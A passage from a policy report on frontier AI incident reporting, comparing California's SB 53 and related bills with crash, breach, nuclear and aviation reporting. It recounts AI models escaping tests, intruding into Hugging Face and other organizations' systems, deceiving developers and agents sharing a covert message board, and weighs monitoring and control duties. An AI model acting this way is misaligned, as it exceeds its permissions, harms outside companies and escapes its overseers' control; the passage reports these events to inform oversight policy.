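Of the states and provinces in these federations, only California, New York and Illinois have laws of this kind on frontier models. When companies elsewhere have to report something, they usually report to a national cybersecurity agency. The main exceptions are Canada's provincial privacy commissioners. Schwab and colleagues describe such duties as using reporting channels that governments borrowed from older regulatory regimes. A cybersecurity agency will learn that a server was broken into, but its forms may not require companies to say whether an AI model did it without human direction.

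Only the EU has one office that receives reports directly from model developers and is part of an institution that national authorities must also notify. This gives the EU the legal means to combine the reports, though most of the national reports won't begin until December 2027. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

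Europe's fuller reports won't automatically help other governments. According to one argument in the research that Schwab and colleagues review, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and cheaply vary the paperwork by market. Incident reports are part of that paperwork, so OpenAI could give the AI Office a detailed account of an intrusion and give California nothing. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires the AI Office to send California a copy.

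## What does shared reporting in other industries show?

American officials already share, or compete for, safety information about several older technologies. Four of these reporting systems divide the work between Washington and the states in different ways:

| | Who makes the rules | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated vehicles** | Federal government for vehicle safety, states for permission to use the roads | Both |
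| **Data breaches** | States, with federal rules for some industries | The people affected and, in many states, a state official |
| **Nuclear power** | Federal government, with most states regulating some materials by agreement | The federal regulator, directly or through a state |
| **Aviation** | Federal government | Federal agencies |

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of vehicles and their equipment, while states license drivers and write traffic laws. California also requires companies to get a permit before they put driverless cars on its roads. The state splits that job between the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which oversees vehicle safety, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which protects passengers, as CPUC (2024) explains.

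Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered a list of named companies to report crashes. It didn't need a new act of Congress, because the federal vehicle safety law already lets it require reports from anyone. Under the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash if its automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash had one of these results:

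- someone died or went to a hospital;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user;
- an airbag opened;
- a vehicle needed towing.

Most lesser crashes go into a monthly report. The reporting period starts when the company hears of the facts from any source, including a news story, even if it hasn't verified them. This trigger is much easier to apply than the deception category in California's SB 53, which requires a developer to judge whether an event increased catastrophic risk. NHTSA publishes most of each report, and a company that files late or untruthfully risks penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

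NHTSA has relaxed its crash-reporting order based on experience. It used to require reports of the worst crashes within one day, so companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, yet the agency often didn't follow up for several days. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, because the duplicates added little and sometimes confused its staff. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that about 110 companies will file 9,574 reports a year at a total cost of about $2.4 million, or roughly $250 per report.

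A short deadline is therefore useful only if an official is ready to act on the report. New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines will be more useful than California's 15-day deadline only if someone calls the developer before the 15 days are up. Still, the case for fast reporting is stronger for AI than for car crashes, because an escaped model, unlike a wrecked car, may keep moving.

NHTSA also dropped a rule requiring companies with no new information to confirm that every month. These confirmations were a chore for more than 100 companies, but they would take little work for the five to eight that Brookings thinks SB 53 covers. California officials could then distinguish a developer with no incidents from one that was ignoring the law.

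California collects its own autonomous vehicle crash data. Until April 2026, the DMV required crash reports only from companies with testing permits. It now requires them from every permit holder, in the federal format, and will continue to do so even if the federal government ends its own requirement, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Because the format is the same, a company can fill in one form for both governments.

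The California DMV was less successful at measuring events short of a crash. For years it counted "disengagements", when the automated system switched off or a test driver took over. This made a company look worse if its drivers were careful and took over early. The DMV conceded in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the numbers gave no meaningful insight into safety. The new rules require reports of system failures, hard braking and cars stranded in traffic. Before that, the DMV had learned about stranded cars from social media and the news.

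### The Cruise crash

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise spoke to all three regulators the next day. CPUC (2023) includes an analyst's sworn account of a phone call in which a Cruise employee said the car had stopped immediately and did not mention the dragging. The DMV says the video it saw ended at the first stop. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the full video several times, but the California Highway Patrol, which also attended the meeting, supported the DMV's account.

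At the meeting with NHTSA, technical problems kept the crucial part of the video from playing. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video that day, but the federal report it filed that afternoon left out the dragging. A second report, ten days after the crash, also left it out.

The DMV found out from another government agency, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), and a spokesperson identified that agency as NHTSA. The DMV asked for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13. The CPUC had sent its own request on October 5, which Cruise answered on October 19, according to Dilgassa, in *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa*. Each authority then imposed its own penalty:

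| Authority | What Cruise failed to disclose properly | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | The dragging, at the October 3 meeting | Suspended its permits for driverless cars; no fine |
| CPUC | The dragging, for 15 days | Suspended its passenger service; $112,500 |
| NHTSA | The dragging, in two written reports | $1.5 million and at least two years of closer oversight |
| US Attorney | The dragging, in a report to a federal agency | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

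Claims Journal (2024) reports that the CPUC fined Cruise the maximum it could, $7,500 for each day that Cruise withheld information. Cruise's combined fines of about $2.1 million were probably a minor expense for a company of its size. The state suspensions hurt Cruise far more because they took about 150 cars off San Francisco's streets at once. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

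Overlapping authority helped here. California learned the truth because a federal agency had the video and discussed it with the state, and California could take the cars off the road without waiting for the federal cases, which took about a year. If OpenAI filed an incomplete report with California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), no federal agency would have a mandatory report to compare it with. The AI Office in Brussels might have one, but it has no duty to share it.

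Precise questions helped too. The federal form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, so leaving out the dragging made the report plainly incomplete. An omission from the "short and plain statement" that SB 53 requires would be harder to prove.

But a car crash is much easier to check than an AI incident. The Cruise crash happened on a public street, and the CPUC's analyst had read about it in the newspaper before Cruise called. A model that escapes inside a developer's network may have no outside witnesses. The Hugging Face intrusion had a victim who could notice it, but nobody outside OpenAI could have known about most of the escapes that California alleges.

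Crashes are also frequent and easy to count. Automated vehicle companies reported 927 in the year before the Assembly's June 2026 hearing. Since 2021, NHTSA has recorded only seven serious-injury crashes and two deaths, compared with more than 2,000 crashes in California, Arizona and Texas. If NHTSA had collected reports only after serious harm, as under most of SB 53's categories, it would have had about nine cases to learn from. Although NHTSA can count miles driven and injuries, it is still only planning to ask for comments on how to assess automated driving, according to the Office of Management and Budget. AI developers and regulators have not agreed on a measure comparable to miles driven.

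### Data breach notices

California's legislature also wrote the first US law on data breaches. Since July 2003, the state has required companies to tell Californians when an unauthorized person obtains certain personal data about them. Every other state had passed a similar law by 2018. Congress has never passed a general law, although federal rules cover some industries, such as health care.

The California law affected people elsewhere before other states copied it. In February 2005, ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, began notifying about 35,000 people in California that it had sold their records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. California was the only state that required such notice. After attorneys general in other states objected, ChoicePoint notified about 110,000 people elsewhere. Dozens of states passed their own laws over the next few years.

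Because the states acted at different times, researchers could test whether the laws worked. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, uses consumer complaints of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It compares the change in reported identity theft after a state adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had not yet adopted one. This removes the effects of lasting differences between states, such as wealth, and of national trends that affect every state alike.

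They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. By their account, breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, so the laws prevented no more than about 2% of the total. An early version of the paper, with data only through 2006, found no statistically significant effect. The complaints are an imperfect measure. Many victims never complain, and a breach notice may prompt people to report a theft they would have missed, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

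Breach notices can reduce theft because victims can freeze their credit and companies may spend more on security to avoid sending their customers an embarrassing letter. SB 53's incident reports have neither effect because Cal OES keeps them confidential and nobody has to tell the victim. Their safety benefit depends almost entirely on what officials do with them, so the 6.1% figure is weak evidence for this kind of AI reporting. It is better evidence for requiring developers to notify any company their models break into.

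Nobody could repeat the study for frontier AI. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit, counted 3,158 data breaches and similar exposures in the United States in 2024, and the researchers had dozens of states to compare. Only three states have frontier AI laws, and those laws affect models that people use in every state, so researchers would have no unaffected state for comparison.

The data breach laws also show how differing rules create extra work. A company can meet most of the deadlines by notifying everyone within 30 days, the limit in Florida, Colorado and, since January 2026, California. But a company with customers in both California and Massachusetts has to write two letters, because California requires the letter to describe the breach in general terms, while Massachusetts forbids letters to its residents from describing the nature of the breach.

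Such conflicts are irritating but don't seem ruinous. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), a survey of 600 organizations worldwide, put the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million. Notification accounted for $390,000, or 9%. That $390,000 includes work that a single national law would also require, so the differences between laws must cost less. However, IBM studied large organizations, and a small company with customers in 50 states might find the legal research a heavier burden.

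A national rule might not mean a single report. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 52 federal requirements, in force or proposed, to report cyber incidents. So far the three frontier laws conflict much less than the breach laws do, and a developer can send nearly the same report to all three states.

### Nuclear reactors and radioactive materials

Congress gave the federal government almost complete control of radiation safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor, stations inspectors at each plant and receives reports directly from operators. Depending on the event, an operator has one, four or eight hours to call the NRC, and for many events it must send a written analysis of the cause within 60 days. If an operator declares an emergency, it must be able to alert state and local officials within 15 minutes, and it calls the NRC immediately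 afterward. States have no power over how the operator runs the reactor, but they would have to evacuate people.

The main case on the limits of state power is *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). California had barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of their waste. Two utilities argued that federal law preempted the ban. The Supreme Court agreed that the federal government controlled "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from limited powers it had given to the states. But the Court upheld the ban because California had an economic reason for it. Without a place to put the waste, a plant might have to shut down, and customers would have to pay for it.

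A state law's purpose can therefore decide whether federal law preempts it. If Congress took over AI safety as completely as it did nuclear safety, SB 53 would be vulnerable to preemption because its stated purpose is to protect the public from catastrophic risk. California might still be able to refuse to buy a model because it was unreliable, or limit data centers because of their electricity demand. For now the comparison doesn't help developers much, since Congress has neither created a licensing system for AI models nor reserved AI safety regulation for the federal government.

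The Supreme Court has also allowed state-law claims in later nuclear cases. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it held that a contaminated worker's estate could seek punitive damages under state law. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), it let a whistleblower at a nuclear fuel plant sue her employer under state law for how it had treated her. These decisions would support an argument that SB 53's whistleblower protections could survive a federal law like the FRONTIER Act, though the wording of that law would matter most.

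States have a much larger role in regulating radioactive materials outside power plants, such as those that hospitals use to treat cancer. Since 1959, Congress has let the NRC hand over this work to any state whose program is adequate to protect the public and compatible with the federal one. About 40 states have signed such agreements. A hospital in one of these states reports a serious overdose to the state, which passes the report on to the NRC. The NRC reviews each state's program every few years and can take the work back.

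The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has tested both federal and state regulators. In 2007, its investigators invented a company and got a license for radioactive materials from the NRC in 28 days without meeting an official. They withdrew an application to Maryland after learning that the state would inspect their premises. When the GAO repeated the test in 2016, two of its three fake companies failed to get licenses, and the third got one from a state. Neither level of government was reliably more careful, and the results depended on whether officials visited and looked closely.

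A similar agreement for AI might suit California, since several leading developers have their headquarters there, but state inspectors would have no numerical limit for a model's ability to deceive its developer. For radiation, they can compare a hospital's doses with a legal limit, such as 1 millisievert a year for members of the public. The radiation agreements also cover thousands of license holders whose materials mostly stay within one state, while a handful of AI developers sell the same models everywhere.

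In other respects, reactors are more like frontier AI. Serious accidents are rare but could be enormous, and operators understand their plants better than anyone else. The NRC's inspectors and short deadlines have not always made up for this gap in knowledge. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the pressurized cooling water.

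The operator had assured the NRC the previous autumn that the plant was safe to run, and the NRC had let it delay a shutdown for inspection. GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified the corrosion. In 2006 the operator agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. Ohio had no authority to regulate the reactor's safety, so the NRC had no second regulator to compare accounts with, as regulators did in the Cruise case. It is impossible to know whether a second regulator would have helped.

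### Confidential reports in aviation

A single agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulates aviation safety in the United States. The industry's best-known system for reporting *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, began after a crash that a warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

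The FAA first invited pilots to report their mistakes directly to the FAA, but many did not trust an agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976 it moved the program to NASA, which could not punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew about mistakes, faulty equipment and confusing procedures. Its staff remove identifying details, send urgent warnings to the FAA and airlines, and publish many of the reports in a searchable database.

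In return, the FAA offers limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident;
- the pilot filed a report within ten days;
- the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the past five years.

The FAA may still record the violation and act on evidence it gets elsewhere, so confessing to a serious offense doesn't give a pilot immunity.

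Bommasani and colleagues suggest that reporting systems may work better if they offer such incentives or focus on risks that everyone wants to reduce. Airlines all want to reduce crashes, because a crash frightens passengers away from every airline. AI developers' interests align only partly. They all want to prevent a catastrophe, but a developer that reports a model's deception may lose customers to a rival that doesn't report such problems.

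The immunity would be hard to copy for AI. Unlike pilots, AI engineers have no federal license to lose, and they are more likely to fear an employer than a regulator. Companies mainly fear lawsuits and fines, and waiving those is a much bigger concession than sparing a pilot a suspension. Anonymity would be difficult too. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that most readers could guess which one had let 1,200 agents find a shared message board. AI regulators could still borrow the idea of sending reports to an office with no power to punish. Cal OES comes fairly close, except that it may pass reports on to the attorney general.

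The aviation system has been so successful that NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports in a normal year. Its analysts screen them all but can examine only some in depth. Patterns in other safety data can also go unnoticed. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport outside Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, then counted 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near that airport. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had the data but had not acted on the pattern.

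The other problem is self-selection. Pilots have more reason to report a mistake for which they could lose their license than a routine hazard, so NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports on a subject as a measure of how often it happens. To get a better measure, NASA interviewed about 24,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004. According to the Associated Press, the survey indicated at least twice as many near collisions and bird strikes as other government systems showed. NASA at first refused to release the results, partly because they might alarm passengers and hurt airlines' profits.

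AI officials usually can't calculate an incident rate the way aviation officials can by dividing the number of near collisions by the number of flights. California's allegation that OpenAI's agents escaped more than 80 times would be far more alarming if the company had run 1,000 tests than if it had run 10 million.

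## Which developers, models and events should the duties cover?

To calculate an incident rate, officials would have to decide whose tests to count, which models to include and what qualifies as an incident. A legislature can make each of these choices separately. It could cover only the five largest developers but ask about every model they run, or cover hundreds of companies and ask only about deaths. California, New York and Illinois chose a narrow scope for all three, and most proposals since the Hugging Face intrusion would widen at least one.

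### Computing power, revenue and spending

The best argument for a computing threshold is that developers can tell before they train a model whether the law will apply to it. They plan large training runs months ahead and know roughly how many operations each will take. They can't apply a threshold based on danger that early, because they have to build and test a model to learn how dangerous it is.

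A computing threshold also exempts most universities and start-ups without a special clause, since few can afford enough computing to reach it. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million.

But a fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. If computing became four times cheaper, the same training run would cost about $35 million and many more companies could afford to cross the threshold, so the law would cover more models that are no longer at the frontier. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Over time, the law would therefore miss more dangerous models, including some as capable as the ones the legislature had in mind.

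Brookings estimates that California's SB 53 now covers five to eight companies. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 training operations by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 would exceed 10^25. The number of models covered would grow much less under a relative threshold. Their median forecast was that a law covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture 14 to 16 new models a year. The drawback is that a company might not know how large its rivals' training runs were.

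A revenue threshold protects companies that can't afford a compliance department, and officials can check it against ordinary accounts. But revenue measures commercial success, which has little to do with danger. A laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, sell nothing and train one of the world's most capable models with 3×10^26 operations. Unless it had high-revenue affiliates, it would not be a large frontier developer under SB 53, so it would not need a safety protocol. It would not have to publish a transparency report until it released the model. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but California couldn't fine it for failing to. The heavier duties in the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would not apply to this laboratory either, because they cover only developers with both high spending and more than $50 million in revenue.

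Two state bills set thresholds based on developers' spending. California's AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53, would put the heaviest duties on frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no computing threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

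Spending is harder to verify than revenue. A company that spent $110 million could classify $15 million of it as product development and fall below AB 1's threshold. A clear list of which expenses count would help, and another California bill, SB 27, starts one by including computing and staff pay.

### A small model that imitates a large one

Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called *distillation*. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter (the model's adjustable numbers) for each piece of text the model learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion pieces of text therefore takes 4.2×10^24 operations. If its developer then buys 100 billion pieces of text generated by a much larger model, producing that text and training on it might bring the total to 4.4×10^24.

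That is less than 5% of the states' threshold and less than half of the EU's 10^25. The computing would cost about $6 million at the prices above. A model trained to imitate a larger one rarely matches all of its abilities, but it may come close enough to be dangerous in a narrow field such as finding software flaws.

SB 53 counts a model's original training and any later modifications. The small model is not a modified version of the large one, so the large one's training probably doesn't count. New York's original RAISE Act also covered smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build, Reason Foundation notes, which would have included this one. The state has since adopted California's definition.

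Legislators could instead add the large model's training compute to the small model's total. But recent web pages contain a lot of AI-written text, so nearly every new model has learned something from a larger one. The small developer may also not know how much compute the large model took. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models, since two versions of the same model often behave alike. That would help when OpenAI distills its own models, but not when an unrelated start-up distills them.

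No single threshold handles all these cases well, but different duties can have different thresholds. An incident report costs little, so a state could require one from the start-up and the laboratory without revenue. Audits and safety protocols cost more, so it makes sense to require them only of companies with large budgets.

### Who may change the thresholds

An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the final law, only the Legislature can change the definition. That is slower, but companies can be more confident that an official won't suddenly extend the law to them.

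LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) treats overreach as a serious concern and adds that a state agency may lack the knowledge to update a technical definition well. It recommends predictable, periodic reviews with set procedures for any change. For instance, an agency could review the computing threshold every January, publish its evidence and give companies six months before a new threshold applied. A legislature could also limit how far the agency may change the threshold without a vote.

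### Foreign developers of downloadable models

The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has warned that open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI competes with those models, but they do pose a legal problem, because a developer in Shanghai can put a model's weights online and anyone in California can download and run them.

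SB 53 defines a frontier developer without regard to location, so on paper the definition could include the Shanghai company. A California court could hear a case only if the company had some connection to the state, and a free download might not be enough. If the court imposed a fine, the company might have no U.S. property to pay it from, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce it. The company also can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so it often wouldn't know of an incident to report.

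States have more influence over the companies in between. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, points out that California's SB 53 imposes duties only on developers, while the state's vetoed SB 1047 also covered companies that supply computing power. A state could require a cloud company to report serious incidents involving a foreign model on its servers. SB 53 might even apply to an American start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded Chinese model, since the computing power used in the original training counts toward the total. It would be odd to treat the start-up as the model's developer, and the start-up couldn't explain how the Chinese company trained the model.

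A national government can do more about foreign developers than a state or province can. In 2024 the US Commerce Department used its power to restrict technology from foreign adversaries to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. The EU requires foreign developers of the most capable models to appoint a representative in Europe, even if the model is free to download. But no government can recall model weights that people have already copied, so an emergency shutdown order would do little to stop their use.

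### Models that nobody outside can use

A company's most capable model is often unreleased. Testing takes time, and the company may want to use the model for its own research first or may consider it too dangerous to sell. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected companies early access so that they could repair their software, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

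There is a reasonable case for starting most duties at release. Developers abandon many experimental models, and a full report on each would waste time. Customers can't misuse a model before they have access to it. Details of unreleased models are also among a developer's most valuable secrets.

The Hugging Face intrusion weakened this case because it harmed an outside company before any customer could use the research model involved. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered three organizations' systems after a misconfigured test gave them internet access. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as developers use AI to speed up their own research. Companies may also run internal models with fewer safeguards, particularly when measuring a model's full ability.

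From regular reports, officials could learn which unreleased models are more capable than those on the market, what they did in dangerous tests and which safeguards the company had turned off. SB 53's quarterly summaries could already include some of this, but only if a company chooses to assess the risks. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for the assessments, because otherwise a company gains by skipping them or doing them badly. They also argue that a fixed schedule suits internal models better than reporting at each release, and cite METR's view that companies may rush an assessment when a launch depends on it.

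California's SB 27 would go further by requiring large developers to publish independently verified monthly reports on how they divide their computing between research, reducing risks and serving customers (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). If research rose from 30% to 55% of a company's computing within a few months, officials would have an early sign that the company was preparing something new. Competitors would see the same sign, which is a drawback of publishing the figures.

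Officials would have a modest workload, since eight companies would send 32 quarterly reports or 96 monthly ones a year. The testing and monitoring needed to produce them is the larger expense. OpenAI said that stronger security for its training and evaluations had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

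### Reporting before anyone knows what happened

Suppose an engineer finds that a model under test contacted an outside server overnight without permission. She knows which model it was and when it made contact. But under SB 53, whether the company has to report the event depends on facts she doesn't know: whether the model hid what it was doing, whether the test encouraged it, and whether the event shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

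To avoid this problem, Arnold and Llerena would still require a report when an event involves deception or loss of control, but they would not limit reporting to those events. They would add events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model's weights would be reportable even if it hurt nobody.

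A rule based on what the engineer saw, a model under test reaching a system that its developer had not authorized it to access, would be much easier to apply. "Unexpected" is harder to apply because a company can always claim afterward that it expected a result. One solution is to require the company to predict results in advance. If a developer forecast in its safety protocol that its next model would solve fewer than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model solved 60%, the developer could not argue that it had expected this.

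Near misses are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask where a near miss ends and an incident begins, and whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by OpenAI's models between July 9 and July 13, which could be one incident or thousands depending on the rule. A sensible rule would group everything that came from one test and had the same cause, though a company could then report two unrelated failures as one incident.

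Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for tracking near misses in AI, although other dangerous industries have such systems. They propose monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting template so that officials can compare incidents across companies and countries. But they discuss monitoring only for systems already in use, which leaves out internal tests like OpenAI's.

They also cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. These were failures of commercial services, not escapes, but the figure suggests that a state should also take reports from outsiders such as Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion itself.

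### Too many reports and too little looking

Wider rules could give officials too many reports to review. If a developer runs 10,000 tests a day and something odd happens in 0.5% of them, it has 50 events a day, or 18,250 a year. If every event had to be reported, five such developers would file about 91,000 reports a year. At half an hour each, reading them would take about 25 full-time employees, and most of the reports would be unimportant. Reason Foundation rightly warns that excessive reporting "buries insights into true risks".

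Trade secrets are a stronger objection to near-miss reports than to accident reports, because a useful account of a failed escape may describe an unreleased model, the test and the safeguard that stopped the escape. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), but a hacker could still steal them. The state can reduce that risk by leaving detailed logs with the company and asking for them only when it investigates.

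The most serious objection is that a reporting duty rewards companies that monitor less. In the example above, a company that reviewed only 1% of its tests would find about one odd event every two days instead of 50 a day, and would look a hundred times safer to an official who saw only the totals. A law that widens reporting without requiring a minimum of monitoring could therefore make safety worse.

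Different kinds of report can answer much of this:

| Event | Suitable report |
|---|---|
| A model reaches an outside system without permission | A few lines within a day, and a full account after the company has contained the problem |
| A safeguard stops an attempted escape | An entry in a quarterly table, with the number of tests run and the share reviewed |
| A model shows an unexpected dangerous ability | A confidential summary in the next regular report, or sooner if the danger is urgent |

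The quarterly table would address both fatigue and ignorance. A company might report 4,500 odd events in 900,000 tests, all reviewed, and an official could see that it was looking harder than a competitor that reported 45. Arnold and Llerena favor short first notices when a longer report would distract from responding to the incident. They would also let companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. With so few developers, anonymity would give little protection, but combining reports would still save work.

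They would give agencies a narrow power to change which events count, because some kinds will become familiar and no longer worth reporting. Agencies would also need power to investigate, since officials often can't know what to ask until after an incident. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, officials would want to know what instructions the models had and how quickly OpenAI warned the companies affected.

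Arnold and Llerena object to state rules that limit the sharing of internal-use reports. A state agency may not understand a report about a model's deceptive behavior, while a federal security agency that would understand it may never see it. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, and Arnold and Llerena would like the United States to use this provision.

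### OpenAI's request

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation. It also asked for a duty to monitor those models for potential serious incidents and for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. The company had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Governor Newsom signed it.

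The monitoring duty is the best part of the request, because it addresses the incentive to look less hard. The definition of an incident is much weaker. OpenAI would cover "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This includes the Hugging Face intrusion and, because of the word "could", probably some near misses. It appears to leave out:

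- a model that deceives its developer without touching another company;
- a model that destroys a hospital's records but copies nothing;
- a thief who steals the model's weights;
- a model that shows an unexpected ability to design a virus.

It would probably also leave out the incident in which OpenAI's agents used a German website as a message board, unless the agents got past a security control and accessed confidential data.

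Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a regulatory "moat" around OpenAI by raising costs for smaller developers. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it was seeking fewer state rules. It wrote to Newsom, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura's company might gain customers from a monitoring requirement, which makes his criticism more credible. He also accepted that the safeguards may be necessary.

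How much the cost of monitoring protects large developers from smaller competitors depends on the threshold. If monitoring costs at least $5 million a year, it would take at least 0.05% of a $10 billion research budget but at least 5% of a $100 million one. Few start-ups would pay anything if the duty applied only above SB 53's revenue threshold. Kimura would have a good point if it applied to every frontier developer, though a state could reduce the burden by requiring small developers to monitor only their riskiest tests.

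Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticized OpenAI's conduct over the original bill, welcomed the specific request. He wrote that the danger of unreleased models is still a new idea to policymakers, so hearing it from OpenAI helps.

### Newsom's recommendations and AB 1

The state report that the Governor of California published in November recommends going beyond reporting, with independent testing during training, development and deployment, and baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. It would also let the state limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help. If "all AI companies" includes small ones, many of them would struggle to meet a demanding baseline.

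Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on December 7. It changes all three parts of SB 53's scope:

| | SB 53 | OpenAI's request | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing threshold** | 10^26 | No change reported | 10^25 |
| **Heavier duties start at** | $500 million in annual revenue | No change reported | $100 million in annual frontier research spending |
| **Unreleased models** | Summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use | Monitoring during training and evaluation | Risk assessment before internal use, and evaluators assigned by the state |
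| **Reportable events** | Mostly actual harm | Conduct that could expose another party's confidential information | Also loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 |
| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No change reported | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |

The EU already uses the lower computing threshold that Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *RTFB*, so developers that sell in Europe have to count their computing operations against it anyway. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, adopting it would roughly double the number of models covered in 2028. The distilled model described earlier would still not be covered.

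The 24-hour deadline is more doubtful, because a day is enough time for a short notice but not for a useful explanation. Arnold and Llerena think that even events like the Hugging Face intrusion may allow more time, and the federal highway safety agency has already dropped its one-day deadline for crash reports.

AB 1 would also lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers without human direction and one patient died, the event would qualify. The word "catastrophic" fits such an event poorly, and safety protocols would have to address many more dangers. But the change would make it easier to show that a model's deception had increased catastrophic risk, which is the hardest part of SB 53's definition to satisfy.

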